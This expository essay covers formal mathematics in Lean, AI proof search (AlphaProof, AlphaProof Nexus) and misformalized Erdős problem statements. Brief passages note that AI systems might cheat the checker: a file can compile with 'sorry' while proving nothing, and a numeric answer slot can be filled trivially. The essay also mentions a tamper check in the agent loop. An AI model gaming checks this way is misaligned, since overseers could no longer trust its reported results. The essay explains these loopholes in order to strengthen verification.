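# Formal mathematics as open-ended AI research with mechanically checkable results

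## Proof assistants, Erdős problems and the question of delegation

Formal mathematics is mathematics written as code, in a language strict enough for software called a proof assistant to check every logical step. For decades people wrote this code slowly, by hand. AI systems now write much of it, and they also search for hours at a time, with little direction, for proofs of problems that no mathematician has solved. This has made formal mathematics a test case for how much to leave to researchers' judgement, a question that anyone who employs them faces.

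A narrow task is easy to supervise. A professor who asks a student to work out one case of a lemma, by a method she has already sketched, knows roughly what will come back and can tell whether it is right. But this wastes a good student, who might have noticed that the lemma was the wrong one to prove. If she instead asks him to find out something new about prime numbers, she benefits from his ability, but he makes a long series of choices that she has not reviewed and may never hear about, such as which question to pursue, which approach to take and when to give up. An AI agent can make a much longer series of choices, faster than anyone can read them.

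An agent's mandate is what someone has asked and allowed it to do: its goal, its freedom to choose methods, and the actions it may take, such as running programs or going online. A mandate is open-ended to the extent that it lets the agent choose its own questions, methods or stopping point. "Prove or disprove this conjecture, however you like" sets the question but leaves the method open, while "find an interesting conjecture and settle it" leaves both open. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematical research includes choosing questions and developing definitions and conjectures. An agent that only answers other people's questions therefore does only part of that work.

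### Finding a proof and checking one

Mathematics looks like the best case for a broad mandate because checking a complete formal proof is routine, even when finding it took generations.

Hales, in *Formal Proof* (2008), describes a formal proof as one that supplies every intermediate logical step, back to the fundamental axioms, with no appeal to intuition. A program checks the proof by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales uses, has only ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms, plus a mechanism for adding definitions. Checking requires no understanding of the proof's subject or purpose, and it finishes if the proof is finite.

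Nothing comparable exists for finding proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal theory with mechanically listable axioms, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed a few years later that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. A machine can generate every possible proof, shortest first, and check each in turn. This search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but nobody can bound in advance how long that will take. Otherwise the search runs forever, and someone watching it has no general way to tell whether it will ever stop.

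This limit could matter in practice. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom give AI systems 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove. They note that any of these could be independent of the proof assistant's axioms, in which case the task has no solution. No failed attempt would show an agent working on such a problem that it should stop.

For a supervisor, though, the gap is useful. An agent can try thousands of approaches that fail without taking up any of her attention, because she only has to run the checker on its final submission. She does not have to trust the agent or understand how it reached the result.

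A natural-language proof, by contrast, leaves out routine steps and relies on an expert reader to supply them, so checking it takes skill, and even experts miss errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colors suffice for any map, and it took ten years for anyone to find the error. Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper" in geometric measure theory ran to 1,728 pages as a preprint, and Hales wrote that he would count himself fortunate to work through it in a year. In *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) cite the controversy over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement in number theory, as a sign of how hard verification is even for specialists. They add that language models make verification harder by producing wrong steps that look right. A broad mandate to write prose proofs would shift the labour from finding proofs to reading them, and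 capable readers are probably scarcer than finders.

### A theorem in Lean

Much of the AI work on formal mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a theorem with its proof, and below it the same theorem with the proof missing:

```
example : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
example : 2 + 2 = 4 := by sorry
```

The word "example" introduces a theorem without a name. Between the colon and the sign ":=" stands the formal statement, here that two plus two equals four. The proof comes after "by". In the first line it consists of "rfl", short for reflexivity, which tells Lean to compute both sides and confirm that they come to the same thing. (Henri Poincaré remarked that one does not prove that 2 + 2 = 4, one checks it, and Lean does just that.)

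In the second line, "sorry" stands where the proof should be. Lean accepts the line but prints a warning that the declaration uses sorry. It would do the same for a false statement, and the introduction to Lean's reference manual gives an example, a false theorem named "bogus" whose proof is just sorry. The word invokes an axiom, sorryAx, from which anything can be proved, according to Lean's *Axioms* chapter. Mathematicians often use sorry legitimately, writing the skeleton of a long argument with sorry in the gaps and filling them later. But a Lean file can compile and prove nothing, so anyone who receives one from an AI system has to check more than whether it compiles. Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, and one command lists them. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual*, sorryAx appears in that list whenever a theorem depends on a sorry.

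Both "rfl" and "sorry" are tactics. A tactic is an instruction that replaces the current goal with simpler goals, or with none. Yang and colleagues use the example of proving that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The induction tactic splits this goal into two: proving that 0 + 0 = 0, and proving that if the equation holds for some n then it holds for n + 1. The user, either a person or an AI system, applies further tactics until no goals remain.

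Tactics can be elaborate programs, and since anyone can write one, some will have bugs. Every tactic has to produce a proof term, the whole argument spelled out in Lean's core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. According to Lean's manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a faulty tactic can fail to produce a proof but cannot get a bad one accepted. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* classes tactics, however complicated, as untrusted code for this reason. A Lean statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel's work is type checking. An ordinary compiler does a less demanding form of this when it rejects an attempt to add a number to a word.

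Like a tactic, an AI system that writes Lean proofs does not have to be trusted, because the kernel checks the finished term in the same way even if the system is unreliable or trying to cheat. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach a silver-medal score on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, relied on this division of labour. The kernel itself must still be trusted, since a soundness bug there could let through a proof of a false statement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) assumes that Lean has bugs somewhere but expects wrongly accepted proofs to be exceedingly rare.

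Proofs of interesting theorems in Lean usually build on Mathlib, the library that Lean's users have written together, because few can start from definitions as basic as that of a natural number. At the end of 2024, Yang and colleagues counted 161,483 theorems in it. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* later listed 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, from 588 contributors. A proof can be short if Mathlib contains everything it needs, but someone has to formalize any missing standard result first.

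According to Jiang and colleagues, the kernel's acceptance of a proof shows only that the given formal statement follows from the declared axioms, not whether the statement captures the problem its author had in mind, whether the result is new or whether it matters.

### What checking cost when people wrote the proofs

In 1968 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, the first program for checking general mathematical proofs, and it eventually verified a primer on the construction of the real numbers. Many mathematicians thought formalization could never go far. Bourbaki, the French collective that rewrote much of mathematics from its foundations, had called writing formalized mathematics out in full "absolutely unrealizable". But de Bruijn observed that the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary proof stays remarkably stable from one proof to the next,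 so the work of formalization, though laborious, grows roughly in proportion to the length of the ordinary proof.

The four-color theorem gave the effort its first famous success. Francis Guthrie posed the problem in 1852, and after Kempe's failure it stayed unsolved until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled it with a computer in 1976. Their proof made people uneasy because it combined a written argument with computer code that readers could not, in practice, inspect. Rerunning the code would not help much, because a programming mistake would give the same wrong answer every time. An improved proof in 1995 also combined a written argument with code.

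In 2000, Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research set out to use the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) to verify part of the 1995 code. His *Formal Proof*, a 2008 companion to Hales's article with the same main title, recounts that he succeeded but then had to ask whether the statement he had proved about the code was the right one. The only way he saw to settle that was to formalize the entire theorem, which took until 2005. The proof depends on 633 map configurations, and for 137 of them the program has to go through about 20 million cases each. Gonthier (2008), in *The Four Colour Theorem*, estimated that a reviewer need only read the statement of the theorem and that the other 99.8% is self-checking.

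The Kepler conjecture took longer. It asserts that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Hales announced a proof in 1998, again with heavy use of computers, and then decided to formalize it. According to a report in Science, he spent two years teaching himself HOL Light. Along the way he produced a formal proof of the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed loop in the plane that does not cross itself has an inside and an outside. Even this seemingly obvious statement took a lot of work to formalize. Hales and a large team of collaborators finished the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, using HOL Light and Isabelle, another proof assistant.

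In both cases, producing something for the computer to check took more effort than the checking itself. Hales wrote in 2008 that each formal proof starts from a traditional one, which somebody expands until no case or assumption is left implicit, and he called the transcription of even a single proof "a major undertaking". People therefore formalized theorems that mathematicians already had good reason to believe. Using a proof assistant to find out whether a new and doubtful claim was true would usually have been a poor use of several years. If an AI system can write the formal proof itself, it becomes practical to check claims that no expert has read.

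### Erdős and the catalogue

Trying this on research requires a supply of unsolved problems with short, clear statements. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left many such problems. He posed thousands of questions in letters and papers and offered prizes for some, from $10 to several thousand dollars. One typical problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(n log n) over the numbers n in any primitive set is finite, and he asked whether the set of all primes gives the largest sum. Jared Lichtman proved in 2023 that it does.

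Nobody had collected all these questions in one place until Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a list in early 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that he meant the list for his own use and put it on a website, erdosproblems.com, so he could reach it from anywhere. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each question that Erdős had left vague. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 565 of them solved and 652 open.

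On this site, "open" means that Bloom currently believes a problem is unsolved. His disclaimer on open problems warns that papers he does not know of may solve them in part or in full. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025 he changed 111 problems from open to solved, in some cases because someone had rediscovered a proof that was already years old. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, who was working with Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof of Problem 333, which the site listed as open. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

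Deciding whether a problem is open takes some judgement, even with the literature in hand. In an online discussion between Bloom, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), Bloom called it somewhat a matter of taste when a problem counts as solved, for instance if someone has proved a statement for all large integers and only a finite computation remains. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone has put into them, and that many of those AI systems solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it cannot determine whether the problem was still open.

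### Two claims about delegation

Formal mathematics has many unsolved problems and a way to check proofs regardless of their source, which invites two larger claims. The first is that easy checking makes it safe to let an AI agent choose its own questions and methods, because the kernel will reject whatever is wrong and the only loss from unreviewed choices will be computing time. The second is that the same arrangement would work in empirical science, with an experiment or measurement in place of the kernel.

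## Stating a problem so that a machine can check the answer

Both claims assume that a proof the kernel accepts will answer the intended question. But the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if that statement differs from the problem its author had in mind, Lean will accept a correct proof of a different problem. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) calls such a statement a misformalization. The paper describes a public repository of the same name, hosted by Google DeepMind, which holds 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research conjectures.

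### From prose to Lean

Problem 125 in the Erdős catalogue is a useful one to follow through the translation, because it is short and it went wrong. Take the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3, and those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4. Add each number in the one set to each number in the other. Does the resulting set of sums have positive density, meaning, roughly, that it makes up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers? Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, print the Lean version that they gave to AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's proof-searching system. Rewritten with a name for each of the two sets, it reads:

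```
def A : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ digits 3 n, d ≤ 1}
def B : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ digits 4 n, d ≤ 1}

theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(sorry) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
```

The translator must choose a definition for every notion in the prose. The first two lines define the two sets. The expression "digits 3 n" produces the base-3 digits of n, and every digit d must be at most 1. The plus sign between the two sets stands for the set of all sums. Mathlib lacks some notions that research problems need, so the repository keeps 251 files of extra definitions and lemmas, including several kinds of density, and each addition could introduce a mistake.

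A definition can look right and still not mean what was intended. One entry defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and all those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. Lean's number types can cause similar errors. In the natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero and division rounds down. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number. Lean then treats the numbers as natural numbers, and the system ends up with the statement 3/2 = 1, which it can prove.

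Quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") have to cover the right part of the sentence. Problem 274 is whether there is a group (an algebraic structure with a single operation) that can be split exactly into two or more cosets (shifted copies of its subgroups) that all differ in size. The first Lean version fixed an arbitrary group and then required a yes or no answer, so the same answer had to be right for every group. If some groups could be split this way and others could not, neither answer would have been provable. The corrected version begins with "there is a group".

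The statement of a question must also allow for the answer to be no. In the code above, the first "sorry" is a placeholder for the answer. A solver replaces it with True or False and then proves that this value is equivalent to the claim to the right of the "↔" sign, which means "if and only if". The repository has since stopped using this placeholder for yes-or-no questions, partly because it led easily to mistakes with quantifiers. Such a question now appears as a plain assertion with a tag, and a solver may prove or disprove the assertion.

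Questions with a numerical answer still have a slot for it, which leaves a loophole. If the problem is to find the smallest n with some property, a solver could fill the slot with the expression "the smallest n with that property", show that such an n exists, and then prove that its answer is right. Firsching and colleagues acknowledge that Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful, so a person has to review it.

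### Problem 124

In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, on the repository's statement of Erdős Problem 124. Aristotle returned a complete proof.

The problem, as posted, starts from different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, that satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can one write every sufficiently large integer as a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once?

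The posted version is easy because it allows the power zero, which makes the number 1 available once for each dᵢ. Suppose all the powers are listed in increasing order, and N is the next one on the list. For each d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d², ..., dᵏ⁻¹, where dᵏ is at least N. Their sum is (dᵏ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the reciprocals, these sums add up to at least N − 1 over all the d's. So if the earlier powers can produce every integer from 0 up to their total, adding N extends that range without leaving a gap. Every positive integer is therefore such a sum, not just every large one.

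The version that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published in 1996 uses only powers with exponent at least k, and is conjectured to hold for every k ≥ 1. It also requires that the d's have no common factor. The posted version had neither condition. Excluding the zeroth power removes the number 1, so sums of powers of 3, 4 and 7 can no longer reach 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The argument above also fails, because it extends an unbroken run of integers starting at 0, and 1 is now missing. The condition on common factors now matters too, because if all the d's are even, every sum is even. This harder version was still open after Aristotle's proof.

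Most of the trouble here arose in the prose statement, before anyone translated it into Lean. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Firsching and colleagues report that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. The proof therefore settles the problem as posted. Whether it settles "Erdős Problem 124" depends on which text that name refers to, and the kernel would accept the proof either way.

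### Two densities and a problem of Green's

The trouble with Problem 125 came from the word "density". The natural density of a set is the limit of the proportion of integers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. This limit doesn't always exist. For example, the proportion of numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. The lower density (here 1/9) and the upper density (here 5/9) always exist. The informal statements of Problems 125 and 741(i) used the word "density" without specifying which kind.

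Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent first found proofs in which "density" meant natural density. In Problem 741(i), the sums of two members of a set A have positive density, and the question is whether A can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part have positive density too. Under natural density, the agent proved that the answer is no. Bloom then observed that Erdős probably meant upper density. The team amended the statement and the agent proved that the answer is yes, so both answers have valid formal proofs, each for a different reading of the same English sentence.

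For Problem 125 they changed the word to "lower density", and the agent proved that the lower density is zero. This is stronger than a "no" under natural density, which could be true merely because the proportion never converges. But participants in the discussion on Bloom's site pointed out that the upper density might still be positive.

Problem 57 on a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two spaces of functions, both with a certain quadratic structure, are the same. The agent solved a version in which the functions take real values, and the proof checker accepted its proof. Green then told the team that he had meant complex values, a mismatch the accepted proof did not reveal. The agent could not immediately settle the complex case, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample on the cyclic group with three elements. The team formalized the question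 of whether this candidate disproves the conjecture, and the agent proved that it does.

### Guards against the wrong statement

One precaution is to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody adjusts the statement to suit the proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion among Lean users, called for "challenge files" that give the target theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. Tools such as Comparator can then check whether a submitted proof matches the target, although, as he pointed out, the target could itself be misformalized. The Formal Conjectures repository has already served this purpose. In 2026, after people announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (on polynomial maps) and a solution to the Hopf problem (on the six-dimensional sphere), formal proofs of statements already in the repository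 confirmed both results.

This works best for famous problems. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow contrasted a well-known conjecture with a lemma in a preprint whose author says that Lean has validated it. He thought an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean and prose versions of the lemma state the same thing, even with the author's cooperation.

At Formal Conjectures, people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. They also encourage contributors to supply tests, which are small facts that must hold if a new definition is right. More than a third of the repository consists of such tests and of basic lemmas about its definitions. Automated provers regularly try to prove and to disprove the statements, and when the maintainers inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. Any claimed solution of an open conjecture leads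 to another manual inspection. Tsoukalas and colleagues likewise had experts compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture after their agent solved each of nine Erdős problems.

Problems from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) needed more checks, because AI wrote the formal statements as well as the proofs. Google's Gemini model selected 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, and an agent built on Gemini translated them into Lean. The team dropped eight because of a Lean upgrade, leaving 492. Before attempting a conjecture, the proving agent had to prove "test lemmas", which confirm that the formal definition of the sequence gives the right first few terms.

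One of these sequences counts the non-empty subsets of {1, …, n} whose average is a whole number, and it begins 1, 2, 5, 8. If a translator had computed the average with natural-number division, which rounds down, every average would be whole, the sequence would begin 1, 3, 7, 15, and the test would fail at the second term. But a test lemma cannot reveal a mistake in the conjecture itself. The conjecture about this sequence is a formula for its growth, with five correction terms and a bound on the remaining error, and a mistake in any of these would not change the sequence's first terms. People therefore still had to read the results, and they judged 44 of the conjectures correctly formalized, previously unproven and now proved.

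### How often statements are wrong

Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. Firsching and colleagues sort them by cause:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The translator uses a wrong quantifier or connective, or leaves out a hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| Semantic | Lean's types or operations behave in a way the translator overlooked | 103 (35%) |
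| Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts would supply | 23 (8%) |
| Reporting | The statement changed as later texts repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the translator meant | 9 (3%) |
| Mathematical | The source does not express what its author intended, or contains a mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

In 252 of the 291 cases, the error was in the translation rather than the prose. The table includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it probably over-represents the kinds that tests and provers expose easily. An error in the source, like the lost conditions of Problem 124, is harder for a Lean expert to spot because the Lean matches the prose.

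An audit gives a better idea of how often formal statements are unfaithful to their source. The repository's maintainers froze a set of 100 statements for comparing AI systems. Half are solved research results, and the rest are tests, basic lemmas and textbook problems. A check of all 100 after release found 14 unfaithful statements, which the paper treats as a lower bound. In seven, the meaning had shifted slightly but the problem was at least as hard as the original. Four were unprovable as written. Three were weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for proving less than the original problem required.

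Fourteen per cent is a lot for statements that had already passed human review. The rate may be higher for open problems, because writing a proof tends to expose errors, and open problems don't have the proofs that accompany nearly all the tests and basic lemmas in the repository. Firsching and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains until a full proof exists. However, only three of the 14 faults could have led to false credit.

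None of this measures how faithfully AI systems translate on their own. People wrote the repository's early entries by hand. Most recent contributors use AI tools, but human reviewers still check their submissions. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2022 analysis of 150 failed AI translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common error. That study is old for this field, and today's systems may well fail less often or in other ways.

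### Who states the problems

If AI systems supply the proofs and the kernel checks them, stating problems could become the main work left to mathematicians. Yanahama and Sannai propose a similar division of labour, in which people take responsibility for what definitions and theorems mean. To understand what a theorem means, a reader has to read its statement, the definitions it uses, and every further definition those depend on. Gonthier's estimate for the four-color theorem, that a reviewer need read only the statement, makes this sound like less work than it is.

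A tool called Lean Atlas works out which parts of a project can affect what a chosen theorem means. It discards anything used only in the theorem's proof, which the kernel has already checked, and keeps everything the statement and its definitions depend on. It treats Mathlib as trusted. For one theorem about Brownian motion, a model of random movement, this cut the list for human review from 227 items to 14. Across three projects that consist mostly of proofs, the average reduction was 94 to 99%. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, it was only 27%. Fewer items need not mean proportionally less reading time. Because new theories introduce many new definitions, a person would have the most to read when reviewing the most original mathematics.

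An AI agent working on its own may not do this reading. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the histories of nine large human projects in Lean, with more than 6,000 saved changes. At each point they told an agent to "take the next step" and compared its choice with what the people had done. They tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Between 59% and 92% of the agents' modifications were to definitions that contained a sorry, compared with 19% of the people's. People were also 8 to 86 times as likely as the agents to delete a definition.

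Gyevnár and DeDeo measured where agents choose to work, not whether what they write is faithful. Still, the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping agents will revise bad definitions unprompted. A `sorry` marks a missing proof, but a misformalized definition usually looks finished. The instruction was very loose, and an agent told to look for faulty definitions might behave quite differently.

Agents already find misstatements, as the density cases show, and this is the best argument against the idea that stating problems must be left to people. AlphaProof runs on new submissions to Formal Conjectures to catch errors before the submissions are accepted, and reviewers use language models to compare the Lean statement with its source. Formalizing can also improve the original problem. Repeated attempts to formalize Problem 978, on the values of polynomials, showed that the prose version needed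 several more hypotheses, and Bloom's site now includes them.

A prover exposes a misstatement only if it proves or disproves the faulty version and somebody then finds the result suspicious. A slip that makes a statement false may lead to a disproof, and one that makes it too weak may lead to a surprisingly short proof. The seven statements in the audit that had shifted in meaning but were as hard as before would give no such signal. Four of the same 100 statements could not be proved as written, yet AlphaProof went through all 100 in repeated runs and never returned a disproof.

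Even when an agent finds something odd, someone has to decide what the problem should have been. In Problem 741(i), the agent's disproof revealed the ambiguity, and Bloom chose the replacement reading. Green could explain what he had meant by his own problem, but Erdős is dead, so Bloom and the other readers of his papers have to judge what he meant.

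## How AI systems search for formal proofs

An AI system needs a better way to find a proof of a formal statement than trying every possible one, and two methods have dominated. In the older method, a neural network trained only for proving suggests tactics one at a time, and a search program tracks where each one leads. In the newer method, a general-purpose language model writes a whole Lean file and repairs it until it compiles with no `sorry` left. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses the older method. Its AlphaProof Nexus uses the newer one and can also call AlphaProof.

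### Proving as a game

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published AlphaProof's method in Nature more than a year after the system's Olympiad result, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). The method treats proving as a one-player game. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this line of work back to OpenAI's GPT-f, an early language model that generated proof steps. AlphaProof added ideas from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

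A position in the game is a proof state, meaning the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available. A move is a tactic, written as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either a new proof state or an error. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher, and the game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. Because there is no opponent, AlphaProof can return to any earlier position, so it never commits to a move and grows a single search tree for the whole attempt.

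Choosing a move is harder than in chess because a tactic can be almost any string. It may even introduce a new object, such as "the smallest prime factor of n! + 1", the step that gets Euclid's proof of the infinity of primes going. AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, reads the proof state and produces two things: a handful of promising tactics, and an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. The search then repeatedly follows the tactic with the highest value of

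Q + c · p · √N / (n + 1)

Here p reflects how strongly the network favours the tactic, n is the number of times the search has already followed it, N is the total for all tactics from that state, and c sets the weight of the second term. Q is 0.99 to the power k − 1, where k is the estimated number of steps the proof needs. It is about 0.91 for ten steps and 0.61 for fifty. The second term shrinks each time the search follows the same tactic, so the search eventually returns to tactics it has tried less often. *Reap* (2026), which describes a newer tree search with a small model, reports that successful proofs tended to be longer when every difficulty estimate was fixed at zero.

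Some tactics, such as induction, split a goal into several subgoals, and the search must prove all of them. AlphaProof rates such a state by its hardest subgoal and works on that one first. This makes sense because the branch fails if even one subgoal can't be proved.

### Eighty million practice problems

The network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. To do more than imitate human proofs, it needed far more problems than anyone had formalized. The team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary prose into Lean, often in several ways, which produced around 80 million formal statements.

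Many of these translations were surely wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right on the first attempt. This hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a statement that misrepresented its source. It chose at random which to attempt, and the network learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. The scheduler prioritised problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, and raised the computing budget after failures. This reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Producing the translations used another 100,000 TPU-days.

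For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes through a second round of training. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations, analogies and lemmas that might help. It then writes further variants based on the more promising ones, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof trains on these together with the original, and its network specializes in that problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning and compare it to George Pólya's advice to try a related problem first when stuck.

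They measured the effect on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and on 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
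| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The result in the last row used a thousand times as much computation as the one in the second and was roughly 15 percentage points higher. Results also varied by subject. According to the supplementary data from Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof with the most computation solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in algebra and number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

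### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one point below gold. AlphaProof earned 21 points by solving three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 earned the other 7 by solving the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

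AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning for each of its three solutions, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. One of the three was the hardest of the six, which only five of 609 contestants solved. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, gave all three proofs full marks.

Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, but they could not translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong answers for two of the problems it solved, but only 7% for the hardest one.

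The finished proofs can be hard for people to read. One proof, of a 2020 Olympiad inequality, has only two steps. The first cites a standard inequality about averages, and the second uses an arithmetic tactic with some hints to prove the rest. Longer proofs use words like "and" as variable names. This doesn't affect the kernel's check, but a mathematician would have to decipher the proofs to learn why the theorems are true.

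Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas researchers often have to create new ones. AlphaProof Nexus still works with concepts that someone can already state in Lean, but it attempts open problems, and the language model does the planning.

### A language model and a compiler

Tsoukalas and colleagues give AlphaProof Nexus a Lean file containing the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof. Markers in the file show which regions the agent may edit. The agent can add definitions, lemmas and proof steps in those regions, but it may not alter the theorem.

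Another kind of marker encloses a value the agent may choose, such as True or False for the answer to a question. In one case the team marked the step-size schedule of an optimization algorithm this way. The agent found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm converges faster with it than anyone had previously shown.

The basic version of the agent is a loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the file, reasons in prose and makes an edit. Lean compiles the result, and the model uses any error messages to choose its next edit. Each such session is called an episode. If the file still contains a `sorry` at the end, the model writes down what it has learned as a comment, and the next episode starts from that file with no other memory. If the file fails a check for tampering or errors, the agent goes back to the previous version. Several copies of the loop run independently, and they all stop as soon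 as one finds a proof.

The instructions tell the model to work as if there were no next session, and mention George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. An agent with instructions like these will rarely conclude that a problem is hopeless, so the team has to set a budget.

The "full-featured" agent, which Tsoukalas and colleagues used for their main experiments, adds two things to this loop. First, the model can send unfinished lemmas to AlphaProof, which runs a short tree search without test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof may return a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is also useful because it shows the model that its plan depends on something false.

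The second addition lets the copies share their work through a pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some gaps still marked `sorry`. The idea comes from evolutionary search, which DeepMind had used in its earlier system AlphaEvolve. Evolutionary search keeps the better candidates and varies them, so it needs a way to rank them. But Lean only reports whether a proof is complete, so a sketch that lacks one routine lemma fails just as a worthless one does.

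So the team had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare sketches in groups of up to seven and rank them. The team instructed it to distinguish merely technical gaps from gaps that hide the proof's central idea. A program converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and picks the next sketch to work on by a rule much like AlphaProof's: the rating plus a bonus for sketches that the agents have seldom revisited. The ratings have a weaker basis than AlphaProof's estimates of difficulty, because they come from one language model's assessment of another's unfinished work, while AlphaProof learned its estimates from proofs that Lean had accepted.

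### Problem 125 in the loop

Tsoukalas and colleagues print a trace of the full-featured agent working on Problem 125, which concerns sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1.

After five minutes, the model concluded that the lower density of the sums is zero, so the answer must be False. It put this answer into the file, which turned the theorem into "False if and only if the lower density is positive". The forward direction took one line, because anything follows from a false assumption. For the reverse direction, the model had to prove that the lower density is zero.

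The model wrote four lemmas and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three of them in ten minutes. AlphaProof could not prove the fourth, which stated that the lower density is zero and contained nearly all the difficulty. The model labeled this lemma "too monolithic" and broke it up. Its new plan was to look for powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, then study the gaps in the set of sums near those powers.

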